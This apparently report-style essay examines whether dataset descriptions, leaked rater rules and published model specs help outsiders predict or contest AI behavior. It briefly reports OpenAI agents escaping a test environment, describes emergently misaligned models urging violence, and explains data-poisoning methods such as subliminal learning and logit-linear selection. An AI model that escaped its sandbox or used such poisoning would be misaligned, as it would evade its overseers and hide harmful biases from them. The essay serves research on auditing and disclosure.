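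Auditors often have to accept whatever the company offers. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation into how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not test for themselves whether it would do it again.

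## Whether a description of the data predicts the model's values

For some datasets, even an accurate description would lead an auditor to mispredict the model's behavior. Researchers have been finding such datasets since early 2025, and in 2026 they began to measure more generally how well descriptions and other summaries predict behavior.

### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model neutral, open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports, citing co-author Owain Evans, that the model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original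 GPT-4o never did. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly, and arguing for eradicating humanity. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

The control experiments matter most for training metadata. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training data was secure code, or when it was insecure code requested for educational purposes. "Coding tasks whose answers contain security vulnerabilities" would accurately describe both insecure datasets, but only one produced a malicious model. A label for the purpose of each request would have distinguished them, though nobody had much reason to add one before the experiment.

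Ordinary metadata, such as the size of the dataset, would have helped a little. The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 unique examples showed little misalignment. But a reader would still have needed to know that the data was dangerous.

Later experiments produced the effect with many other kinds of data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on medical, financial and sports data each answered 168 questions outside the subject of their training, eight times per question. They gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect with reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Some of the datasets look harmless even when read, including one made up of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder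 solos. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. A list of sources, subjects and prompt types would be the same for a harmful dataset and its control, so a description has to cover the answers to predict the difference.

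Published rates of emergent misalignment are uncertain because they can change a lot with the choice of questions, judge or scoring threshold. Most studies ask a language model to judge answers to between a handful and about fifty questions. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways. They cite an observation from OpenAI's study that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave harmful recommendations. An auditor who correctly predicted that a model would be misaligned might therefore still test it for the wrong faults.

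### Whether the effect was predictable

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and the answer affects what a useful description would contain. OpenAI's researchers found that the training strengthens patterns of activity inside the model that resemble a misaligned persona. If they are right, a description should cover the character that the training answers imply. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They think the damage spreads to questions that resemble the training data. If so, a description should cover the data's subject and format.

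Li and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of models and datasets. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test questions was from that average. The closer a question was to the training data by this measure, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models that had not received the harmful training.

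This is good evidence that emergent misalignment follows a pattern that researchers can detect before training. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, so the correlation would probably be weaker for individual questions. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. The method starts from data already known to be harmful and predicts which questions will draw out harmful answers, so it would not tell an auditor whether an unfamiliar dataset is dangerous. It also requires access to the training prompts and the original model's internal activity.

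One of their findings applies more directly to published descriptions. They rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as ordinary advice about programming. Changing only the format cut the misalignment by 52.5% on average. The advice format did more harm than the code format. A developer could easily record the format and publish it without revealing any examples.

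Metadata can also help when tests of the model are misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. They looked aligned in standard tests but misbehaved when a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, set up a coding task. They misbehaved more often when the mix contained more insecure code. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. An auditor who knew only the standard test results would have passed these models. Metadata that said "includes code with security flaws" would have given the auditor a reason to repeat the tests in a coding context.

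### Preferences hidden in number sequences

Insecure code looks suspicious to a programmer, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a preference from data in which a reader would see no sign of that preference. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a "student" model, which started from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student often named the owl as its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

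"Number sequences generated by a language model" would accurately describe this data, but neither that description nor reading all the numbers would help anyone predict that a model trained on it would favor owls.

The training method can matter as much as the data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that loved cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, the student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time. When they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, the rate reached 87% with the smallest possible add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree, because other ways of limiting how much the model changes also strengthened the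 effect, and so did adding more unique examples. Two companies could therefore train on the same numbers, publish the same true description of them, and end up with models that have different preferences. Cen and Alur made the same point about hiring systems, where the data did not determine a single model.

Subliminal learning works much better when teacher and student share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the test from preferences to a skill. A teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and students trained on those answers. In the most successful version, a student from the same base model improved its letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to 59.8%. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

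This limit makes the EU form's field on synthetic data more useful, but only if outsiders also know which models share a base. They can't learn that from the model names in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra. An auditor would also want to know the teacher's system prompt, because the teacher's preference for owls came from that prompt.

Feng and colleagues discuss a related method called "phantom transfer". A teacher model that likes something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to it. Students from other model families can still pick up the preference from the remaining answers. Later work found that these answers contain subtle traces of the preference, and that people and language models can often identify it by reading them. A careful reader could therefore have flagged this data even though it passed the filters.

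The other method, logit-linear selection, is more worrying for anyone who relies on preference labels, because it requires no new text. It starts with an existing dataset of preference pairs and a system prompt *s* that expresses a bias. For each user prompt *p*, with a preferred answer *r*⁺ and a rejected answer *r*⁻, it calculates

*w* = [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*)],

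where P is the probability that the teacher gives an answer. The score is high when the biased system prompt makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two answers are equally likely without the system prompt, and the preferred one is twice as likely with it, *w* is log 2, or about 0.69. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains the student on them, and the student can acquire the bias.

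The pairs in such a dataset are all genuine and accurately labeled. A dataset card could truthfully call it a filtered subset of a public collection and name the people who made the original judgments. The bias comes entirely from the choice of pairs, so a description would have to include the selection rule to reveal it. Orr asked for the selection rules of web crawlers for much the same reason.

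### How well descriptions of values predict the effects of training

These cases show that accurate descriptions of the data can fail to predict a model's values, but researchers chose or designed the data to produce surprising results. The study by Liu and colleagues is closer to a general test. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and found enough public preference data to train on 49 of them. For each, they trained separate copies of four base models, once on 4,000 preference pairs and once on written examples of the value in action. They measured how each copy's behavior changed on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

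They did not simply subtract the old score from the new one, because a model that already follows a value closely has little room to improve. Let *a* be the model's score for a value before training and *a*′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The effect of training is

- (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rose or stayed the same
- (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it fell.

Suppose training a model on humility raises its honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so the effect is 0.5. If the score had instead halved to 0.3, the effect would be −0.5. Repeating this for every combination gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns for each base model and training method.

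Liu and colleagues predicted the table from descriptions using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If similar descriptions predicted similar behavior, training on one value should have had its largest positive effects on the values with the most similar descriptions. The rank correlation was only 0.05, so this pattern was almost absent.

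They then gave the same program examples of behavior. For each value, a model wrote answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it, and the program represented the value by the average difference between the two. This predicted the effects of training substantially better than the descriptions did. The best methods used the model's internal activity while it processed such answers, and reached 0.45. The highest possible result was 0.89 because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while the effects of training are not. For example, training on humility may increase honesty more than training on honesty increases humility.

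The gain from examples is the most useful result for published metadata. It suggests that outsiders learn less from a developer who lists "honesty" and "care for others" in an alignment target than from one who shows how the model should answer particular questions. Similarly, rater instructions with worked examples would probably be more informative than a list of label names. A company could write such examples for publication without releasing private conversations.

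The program measured only similarity of meaning, so the figure of 0.05 does not show how much a person could predict from a description. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Descriptions of empathy and conspiracy theories have little in common, but a reader might guess that a model trained to comfort people would be less likely to contradict them. The study did not test whether people, or language models that can reason, could predict the table from the descriptions.

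Descriptions were also poor predictors of how firmly a model would hold its values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on different sets of six values. They inserted a message into each conversation that made the model appear to have acted against one of its values, and checked whether the model went back to following its values. Models did so more reliably when the internal activity associated with the six values was similar (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions had a correlation of 0.12 with how reliably models went back, which could easily be chance.

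Taxonomies of values had related problems. A useful taxonomy would put two values in the same category if training on them has similar effects. Liu and colleagues tested two existing taxonomies and one of their own, ValueMap, by this standard. The score in the table is the number of standard deviations by which a taxonomy beat random groupings with categories of the same sizes.

| Taxonomy | How its makers grouped the values | Score |
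| --- | --- | --- |
| Values in the Wild | By similarity of descriptions | 0.95 |
| LitmusValues | A language model sorted them into 16 categories based on theories of human values | 1.62 |
| ValueMap | By activity inside an Olmo model | 2.61 |

Values in the Wild was only slightly better than a random grouping for this purpose. An auditor who learns that a company trained its model on one value in a category should therefore be cautious about expecting improvement on the others. ValueMap was developed on one Olmo model, but it also outperformed the other two taxonomies on Qwen models. This suggests that different models organize values in similar ways. If they do, outsiders could use a taxonomy built from an open model to choose tests for a closed one.

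### Searching the data for warning signs

An auditor with access to the data could search the data itself for signs of trouble instead of relying on a description. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on four datasets that teach hidden preferences for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. They searched for words related to each preference, such as the names of Reagan's family members and policies. They also had GPT-4o rate the data for hidden signals, after telling it how subliminal learning works and which preference to look for.

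Both checks predicted 0% for every dataset, but training on the panda data led a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to name the panda as its favorite animal 63.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because the researchers had already used people and language models to remove examples with visible signs of the preference. Checks of the same kind were bound to do badly on what was left. The experiment shows that data can pass such checks and still have a strong effect, but not how often this happens with ordinary data.

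Wang and colleagues proposed another method, which averages the model's internal activity over the training examples. They add a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activity while it answers a question such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the target. The table shows the results for a smaller Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

| Preference | Before training | After training | Word and meaning checks | Prediction from internal activity |
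| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 0% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 0% | 83.0% |

The method did well on pandas and the United Kingdom. It predicted less than half of the increase in the preference for Reagan. For New York City, it predicted a small rise, but the preference almost disappeared. Training on ordinary data also reduced that preference, so the fall may have had little to do with the hidden bias. The researchers tried several multiples and reported the best result, which someone forecasting before training could not do.

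Their safety tests give another reason not to rely on labels. They tested the smaller Qwen model with prompts designed to extract dangerous answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 45.40% after training on insecure code, and to 47.85% after training on secure code. Giving in to an attack is a different fault from volunteering malicious advice, so this does not contradict the earlier finding that secure code causes no emergent misalignment. But an auditor who assumed from the label "secure" that the data could not make the model less safe would have been wrong.

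### Forecasts from an auditor's written report

*Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a written description can predict behavior. Its benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of bad behavior. Some of the datasets contain only reliable facts about subjects such as astronomy. Ten each contain 1,000 examples of a single fault, written subtly enough to get past an AI safety monitor. The rest are samples of real training data, most of them with bad examples mixed in.

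Chen and colleagues measured each behavior with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is "a bold and smart move", and the sycophantic option congratulates them. They counted a case as positive if the model chose bad options more often after fine-tuning, and the increase was both statistically significant and larger than the change harmless fine-tuning usually causes in that model.

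Frontier language models were poor forecasters when the researchers simply gave them 100 training examples and asked for a probability. The 17 models tested had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behavior did worse than chance, at 0.45. The researchers' own method reached 0.80 by combining four signals:

- the base rate, or how often this kind of bad behavior had appeared after earlier training runs
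- a corruption score for how coherently the data pushes a model toward this behavior
- a spillover score, which is the dataset's highest corruption score for any of the 16 behaviors
- the model's susceptibility, or how often it chose the bad option before fine-tuning.

The corruption and spillover scores depend on a written report. An AI auditor, built on GPT-5, samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes at most 200 words about any harmful patterns, with an estimate of how common each one is. It is not told which model will be trained on the data or which behavior is being forecast. A second language model then reads the report and scores the dataset for each behavior.

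A logistic regression turns the four signals into a probability of bad behavior. That probability is 12% when all four are average, and rises to 48% when the corruption and spillover scores are both one standard deviation above average. The regression gives spillover far more weight than corruption toward the behavior in question, because a dataset that strongly encourages one fault tends to produce several. This fits the experiments on emergent misalignment, and it means an auditor who reads that the data contains flattery should also test for other faults.

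The auditor's report on one dataset shows how such a description differs from the summaries companies publish. The dataset consists of business advice in which the assistant agrees with users who are wrong. A developer could accurately describe it as 1,000 synthetic conversations about business. The auditor reported that 98% to 100% of the answers endorsed the user's premise, that 80% to 90% wrapped a mild caveat in praise, and that 60% to 70% made risky or ethically dubious tactics seem normal. Both descriptions are short and reveal no private text, but only the auditor's would help a reader predict sycophancy.

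Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the forecast came from reading the data.

| Signals used | Reads the dataset | AUROC overall | AUROC when comparing cases of the same behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | No | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Base rate and susceptibility | No | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| All four | Yes | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The base rate scores well overall because some kinds of bad behavior are much more common than others. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given behavior, so a company cannot use it to decide which dataset to avoid. Reading the data adds only 0.06 to the overall AUROC but 0.09 when the forecaster compares cases of the same behavior, which is closer to an auditor's problem. Chen and colleagues call the two-signal version "metadata only", but it includes no description of the dataset, so its result does not measure the value of a public summary.

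The experiment also does not show how well the report would work on its own, because the model that scored the datasets also saw some of the training examples. Those examples alone were probably not enough, since frontier models did badly with 100 of them. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an AUROC of 0.79 when the researchers gave it the four signals. A direct test would give the scoring model only the report, and then only a company's public summary of the same data.

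Even so, the result supports publishing descriptions if their writers aim to help readers predict behavior. A writer needs access to the data and a reason to look for problems, and a company's own staff may lack that reason. An independent auditor could write the report without publishing the data, and under Plan A, members of the public could request a report themselves. In the dementia example, the daughter could learn from a useful report how often raters preferred refusals when someone outside the conversation was in danger, and whether the chosen answers treated that danger as important.

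### How often a warning would be right

An AUROC of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of warnings are correct. About 22% of the cases in Chen and colleagues' test were positive. On a version with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, their method was right 69.7% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that it classifies 70% of positive cases and 70% of negative cases correctly, about 40% of its warnings on the original test would be correct.

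Among 1,000 cases with the original mix, 220 would be positive, and the method would correctly warn about 154 of them and miss the other 66. It would also wrongly warn about 30% of the 780 negative cases, or 234. About 40% of its 388 warnings would therefore be right.

A warning would still be useful, since it would raise the chance of finding a problem from 22% to 40%. An auditor who tested only the cases with warnings would find 70% of the problems with 39% of the work. But a warning would be weak grounds for accusing a company, because most warnings would be wrong.

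The share of correct warnings would be lower if bad outcomes were rarer. Chen and colleagues designed many of their datasets to cause harm, so their 22% rate of bad outcomes may be well above the rate for ordinary training data. The table keeps the accuracy at 70% and changes only the rate of bad outcomes.

| Share of cases that are positive | Warnings per 1,000 cases | Correct warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
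| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | 388 | 154 | 40% |
| 10% | 340 | 70 | 21% |
| 2% | 308 | 14 | 5% |

Chen and colleagues also tested only fine-tuning on about 1,000 example answers at a time, not pretraining or reinforcement learning. In about 15% of the positive cases involving potentially harmful data, the rate of bad answers rose by less than one percentage point.

Multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to behavior in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, and models trained on the remainder chose fewer bad options. They then had an AI auditor hold long conversations with versions of GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered and unfiltered data. On a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the most concerning, the average scores were 2.91 and 2.95, too close to show any benefit from filtering.

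The benchmark's 16 behaviors are all faults, such as deception, sabotage and flattery, so a forecaster knows in advance which answer is bad. Many disputes about values concern a choice between two good things. In the dementia example, a model has to weigh the father's independence against other drivers' safety, and the benchmark has no questions about how training would shift that balance. Liu and colleagues measured such conflicts, but even their best method predicted the effects of training only moderately well.

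## Whether publication has let outsiders contest a model's behavior

A document can help critics contest a model's behavior even if it is useless for predicting that behavior, because they already know what the model did. In six disputes since 2019, outsiders could cite a text that a developer had published or someone had leaked.

| Case | What outsiders could read | Who used it | What they demanded | What changed |
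| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 2019 | Published labels and images | A researcher and an artist | A rethink of how AI classifies people | The makers announced the removal of about half the images of people |
| 80 Million Tiny Images, 2020 | Published labels and images | Two auditors | A review of the labels | The makers withdrew the dataset |
| Books3, 2023 | Published source lists and the books | Authors | Payment and control over their work | Lawsuits with mixed results |
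| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Leaked rules for staff and contractors | Reporters, senators, attorneys general | Drafts, reasons, protection for children | Meta deleted some rules and restricted teenagers' access |
| xAI's annotator rules, 2025 | Leaked instructions | Reporters | No official demand | No known change |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Successive published versions | A bereaved family | Damages | The family alleged intent instead of recklessness |

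### Offensive labels in image datasets

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that researchers have used since 2009 to build and compare image-recognition programs. Its makers took its categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words, and paid online workers to sort the images. *Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen, examined the 2,833 categories for people. Many were ordinary, such as "grandfather" and "cheerleader", but others were slurs, insults or diagnoses. A child in sunglasses appeared under "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob".

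A reader could have objected to ImageNet's categories for people just by reading their names, whereas most errors in dataset documentation come to light only when someone inspects the data. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a stranger is a kleptomaniac or a debtor, yet ImageNet had a category for each. It also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, which a photograph can't distinguish either.

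Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the "person" categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors uploaded a photo of themselves and saw which label the model gave them. When ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove half of the 1.5 million images of people, Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

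The removal probably started independently of the essay, though the publicity may have hurried the announcement. By Crawford and Paglen's own account, the images of people began to disappear from ImageNet's website in January 2019, eight months before they published. ImageNet's makers told WIRED (2019) that the work was part of an "ongoing" effort.

The removal also had little effect on the models people were using. Most had been trained on a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, as WIRED explains, and only three of those described people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. ImageNet Roulette gave users insulting labels because its makers had trained it on ImageNet's other person labels to show their effects.

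A second dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, came from MIT and also used nouns from WordNet as labels. It held about 79.3 million images from Google Images in some 75,000 categories, and anyone could search a smaller version on MIT's website, according to a Register article quoted on Seenthis. In June 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, who later audited LAION's data, reported that its labels included a racial slur for pictures of Black people and "whores" for pictures of women holding their children. They believed theirs was the first critique of the dataset.

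According to VentureBeat, the auditors had suggested that the dataset's makers assess its labels, as ImageNet's makers had done. The makers instead withdrew the whole dataset within days. In a letter described by Gizmodo Australia, they explained that there were too many images to check by hand, and that at 32 by 32 pixels the images were too small to inspect reliably. The makers credited the audit, so the link between criticism and change is clear in this case.

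These are the strongest cases for publishing labels. The critics did not have to infer anything about a model or prove that it had harmed someone, because a slur in a list of categories is objectionable whatever happens in training. But few labels are objectionable in themselves. In the dementia example, critics would object to what the rater had counted as harmless, not to the word "harmless" on the preference pair.

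Withdrawing a dataset can also make later criticism harder. Crawford and Paglen point out that people had already downloaded such collections many times and built systems with them. Once the original goes offline, researchers can no longer trace a system's faults to the dataset's labels. MIT's researchers asked everyone to delete their copies of 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10, a popular test set drawn from the same images, survives because its makers had labeled it independently. An archive open only to vetted researchers would keep the evidence without still distributing the slurs, though someone would have to pay for it and decide whom to admit.

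### Books3 and claims about rights

Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site, became part of the Pile in 2020 and is listed in the Pile's documentation. In 2023 Meta also named it as a source for its first Llama model. Three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta that July and cited the company's list of sources. In September The Atlantic published an index that any author could search by name, and more lawsuits followed.

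In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta on its use of the books in training, because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their work. In a separate case, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. That settlement covered books from two pirate libraries other than Books3, and the authors learned through the lawsuit that Anthropic had downloaded from them. The published list had helped the authors bring the suit, which let them demand records that supported a stronger claim.

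An author who finds her novel in a list of training sources has most of what she needs to start a copyright claim. She owns the work, and the list is evidence that the company copied it. A 100,000-word novel would be only one ten-millionth of a trillion-word training set, but that hardly matters because the company would still have copied it.

A critic of the model's values would have to show much more. If the list included fifty popular books that tell wives to obey their husbands, the critic would need evidence that those books changed the model's answers. Fifty books among 200,000 might not change them, especially if the developer later trained the model to answer differently. Unlike the novelist, the critic would also have no legal right to invoke.

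The lawsuits may also have made source lists rarer, as Orr suggests. Meta's paper on its next Llama model came out in the same month as the first lawsuit and no longer named its sources, though Meta may well have settled the wording before then. When a company shortens its source list to avoid copyright claims, critics of the model's values lose that information too.

### Meta's leaked rules

In August 2025 Reuters obtained a confidential Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Global News carries the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

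The document paired rules with worked examples. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech. It could invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family if it added that the claim was untrue. The standards suggested responding to a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

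No public summary under EU or California law is as informative about values as Meta's document. In *15th August 2025*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems can be expected to behave, though he found it understandable that Meta had kept this one confidential. The worked examples make it useful, because a reader who knew only that Meta banned "hate speech" would have expected the rules to forbid content they allowed.

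Even so, the standards recorded what Meta would tolerate, which may differ from what its chatbots usually did. They stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta spokesman Andy Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. A critic could use the document to show that Meta had approved a kind of conversation, but would need tests or users' transcripts to show how often it happened.

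Meta deleted the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation one day after the story appeared. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every draft of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, and records showing who had changed the rules, when and why. These are the dated records of decisions that Orr finds missing from published summaries.

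Ten days later, attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) counts 44 states, while Quartz counts 42 states and two territories. Jonathan Skrmetti, who led the group, distinguished an algorithm that goes wrong, which a company can fix, from executives who "adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming". The document let officials accuse Meta of deciding to allow bad conversations that the company could otherwise have described as malfunctions.

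Only Meta's rules had leaked, so the attorneys general could not say what the other 12 companies allowed. They could only ask that the companies' policies protect children. Meta declined to give Reuters its revised standards, so outsiders could not check those either. The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta soon barred teenagers from chatbot characters such as "Step Mom", and that a spokeswoman admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

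### xAI's annotators

In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the people who train Grok, whom it calls tutors, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". These instructions were also leaked, and they directly concerned values, because deciding what counts as woke is a political judgment. An outsider who knew of them could test whether they had shaped Grok's answers, for example by asking about the same protest twice and changing only its cause.

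Officials did not respond to xAI's instruction on the scale that they did to Meta, perhaps partly because the instruction broke no obvious law. An official who tried to punish Grok's politics would also face a free-speech defense, which xAI has already raised against AB 2013's much milder demands. Parents and attorneys general of both parties could unite against sexual conversations with children, but xAI's critics and admirers disagreed about whether its instruction was even a problem.

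### What leaks imply for disclosure

The two leaks weaken one argument against publication, that useful descriptions of a model's intended values would be too hard to write. The companies had already written them because they needed to tell hundreds of contractors how to judge an answer. Requiring companies to publish these instructions would create far less work than requiring a new study of each dataset.

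The leaks do not show that the writers would have produced the same text if they had expected the public to read it. Lawyers might remove the worked examples and leave only principles nobody could object to, and managers might then explain the real limits to contractors in meetings. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for the version that contractors received, with its date, and by questioning some of them about it. Hawley's demand for every draft also reduced the risk, because Meta could not rewrite in August what it had circulated in the spring.

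Leaks are also a poor sample of companies' instructions, because sources rarely risk their jobs to reveal a sensible rule and reporters publish the passages that shock readers. Outsiders can therefore infer little from two scandalous documents about the instructions at other companies. Regular publication would let them compare companies, and it would sometimes clear a company of suspicion.

### Published alignment targets

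OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the most detailed statements of intended values that developers publish voluntarily. Because each company chose its own standard, a critic can object that a model lied without first arguing that honesty is good. But the standard has to be definite enough for a model to break it. Liu and colleagues started from 211 values that other researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution. They kept 66 after removing duplicates and values that were not concrete, could not be tested in a single episode, or had no clear contrast. Some of the discarded values may be very important, but a short test could not show that a model had violated them.

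Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve models requests that force a trade-off and compared the answers of the five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Model Spec. Requests on which those five models strongly disagreed were 5 to 13 times as likely as other requests to produce frequent violations of the spec. An auditor can therefore use disagreement between models to find weak points in a published specification, without access to training data.

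The same study shows why such complaints are hard to settle. Three language models judged whether the answers complied with the Model Spec, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.42 out of a possible 1. A developer accused of breaking its own rule can often argue, with some justification, that the rule permits the answer. The finding also gives developers a specific problem to fix, since clearer rules would leave less room for this defense.

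The first prominent attempt to use a published target in court came from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI that August and in October filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which compares three versions of OpenAI's rules.

| Date | Relevant text, as the family's lawyers present it |
| --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Self-harm is on a list of inappropriate content, for which the assistant should give a refusal |
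| May 2024 | The assistant should offer crisis resources, and "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content and falls under risky situations that need extra care |

The 2022 text is a rare published example of instructions to the people who produce training data. It includes an instruction to "still take on a task" when the assistant should refuse it, which makes sense only if the reader is writing or judging example answers. The later texts are addressed to the model or describe how it should behave.

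*OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the family changed its allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The new allegation depended on comparing versions of the rules, because the lawyers needed to show that OpenAI had replaced a stricter rule. OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment.

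The texts are less damning than the complaint suggests in treating the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The rule defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who says he is in despair has not asked for such material. The 2025 version still barred the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Many people would also think it kinder for a chatbot to keep talking to someone in crisis than to reply "I can't answer that".

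The lawyers have a stronger argument when they say that the rules conflicted. According to the complaint, the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. A model that follows all these instructions could easily accept a false explanation, such as a claim that the user is writing fiction. An outsider could have noticed this conflict in the published text and tested it before anyone was hurt.

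### Stated intentions and records of training

The Raine complaint often treats the Model Spec as the program itself rather than a statement of what OpenAI wanted. For example, it alleges that the May 2024 Model Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT to continue conversations. But OpenAI published that text five days before it launched GPT-4o, so training may have followed an earlier draft or other instructions altogether. The text also doesn't specify which training examples OpenAI used or how much weight they had.

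If ChatGPT did what the family alleges because it had learned the published rules, the people who wrote them are at fault. If it did so despite a rule against enabling self-harm, the fault lies in the training or testing. The family alleges both failures, and either would count against OpenAI, but someone who wanted the company to correct the model would need to know which had happened. Training records might show this. For example, raters' choices before and after May 2024 would show whether the company had begun to reward longer conversations about suicide.

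The order of events is weak evidence that the rule change had an effect. Ostrovsky reports that Raine's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, after OpenAI changed its rules in February. But his condition was also getting worse during those months, and OpenAI could have changed the model in ways the Model Spec did not mention.

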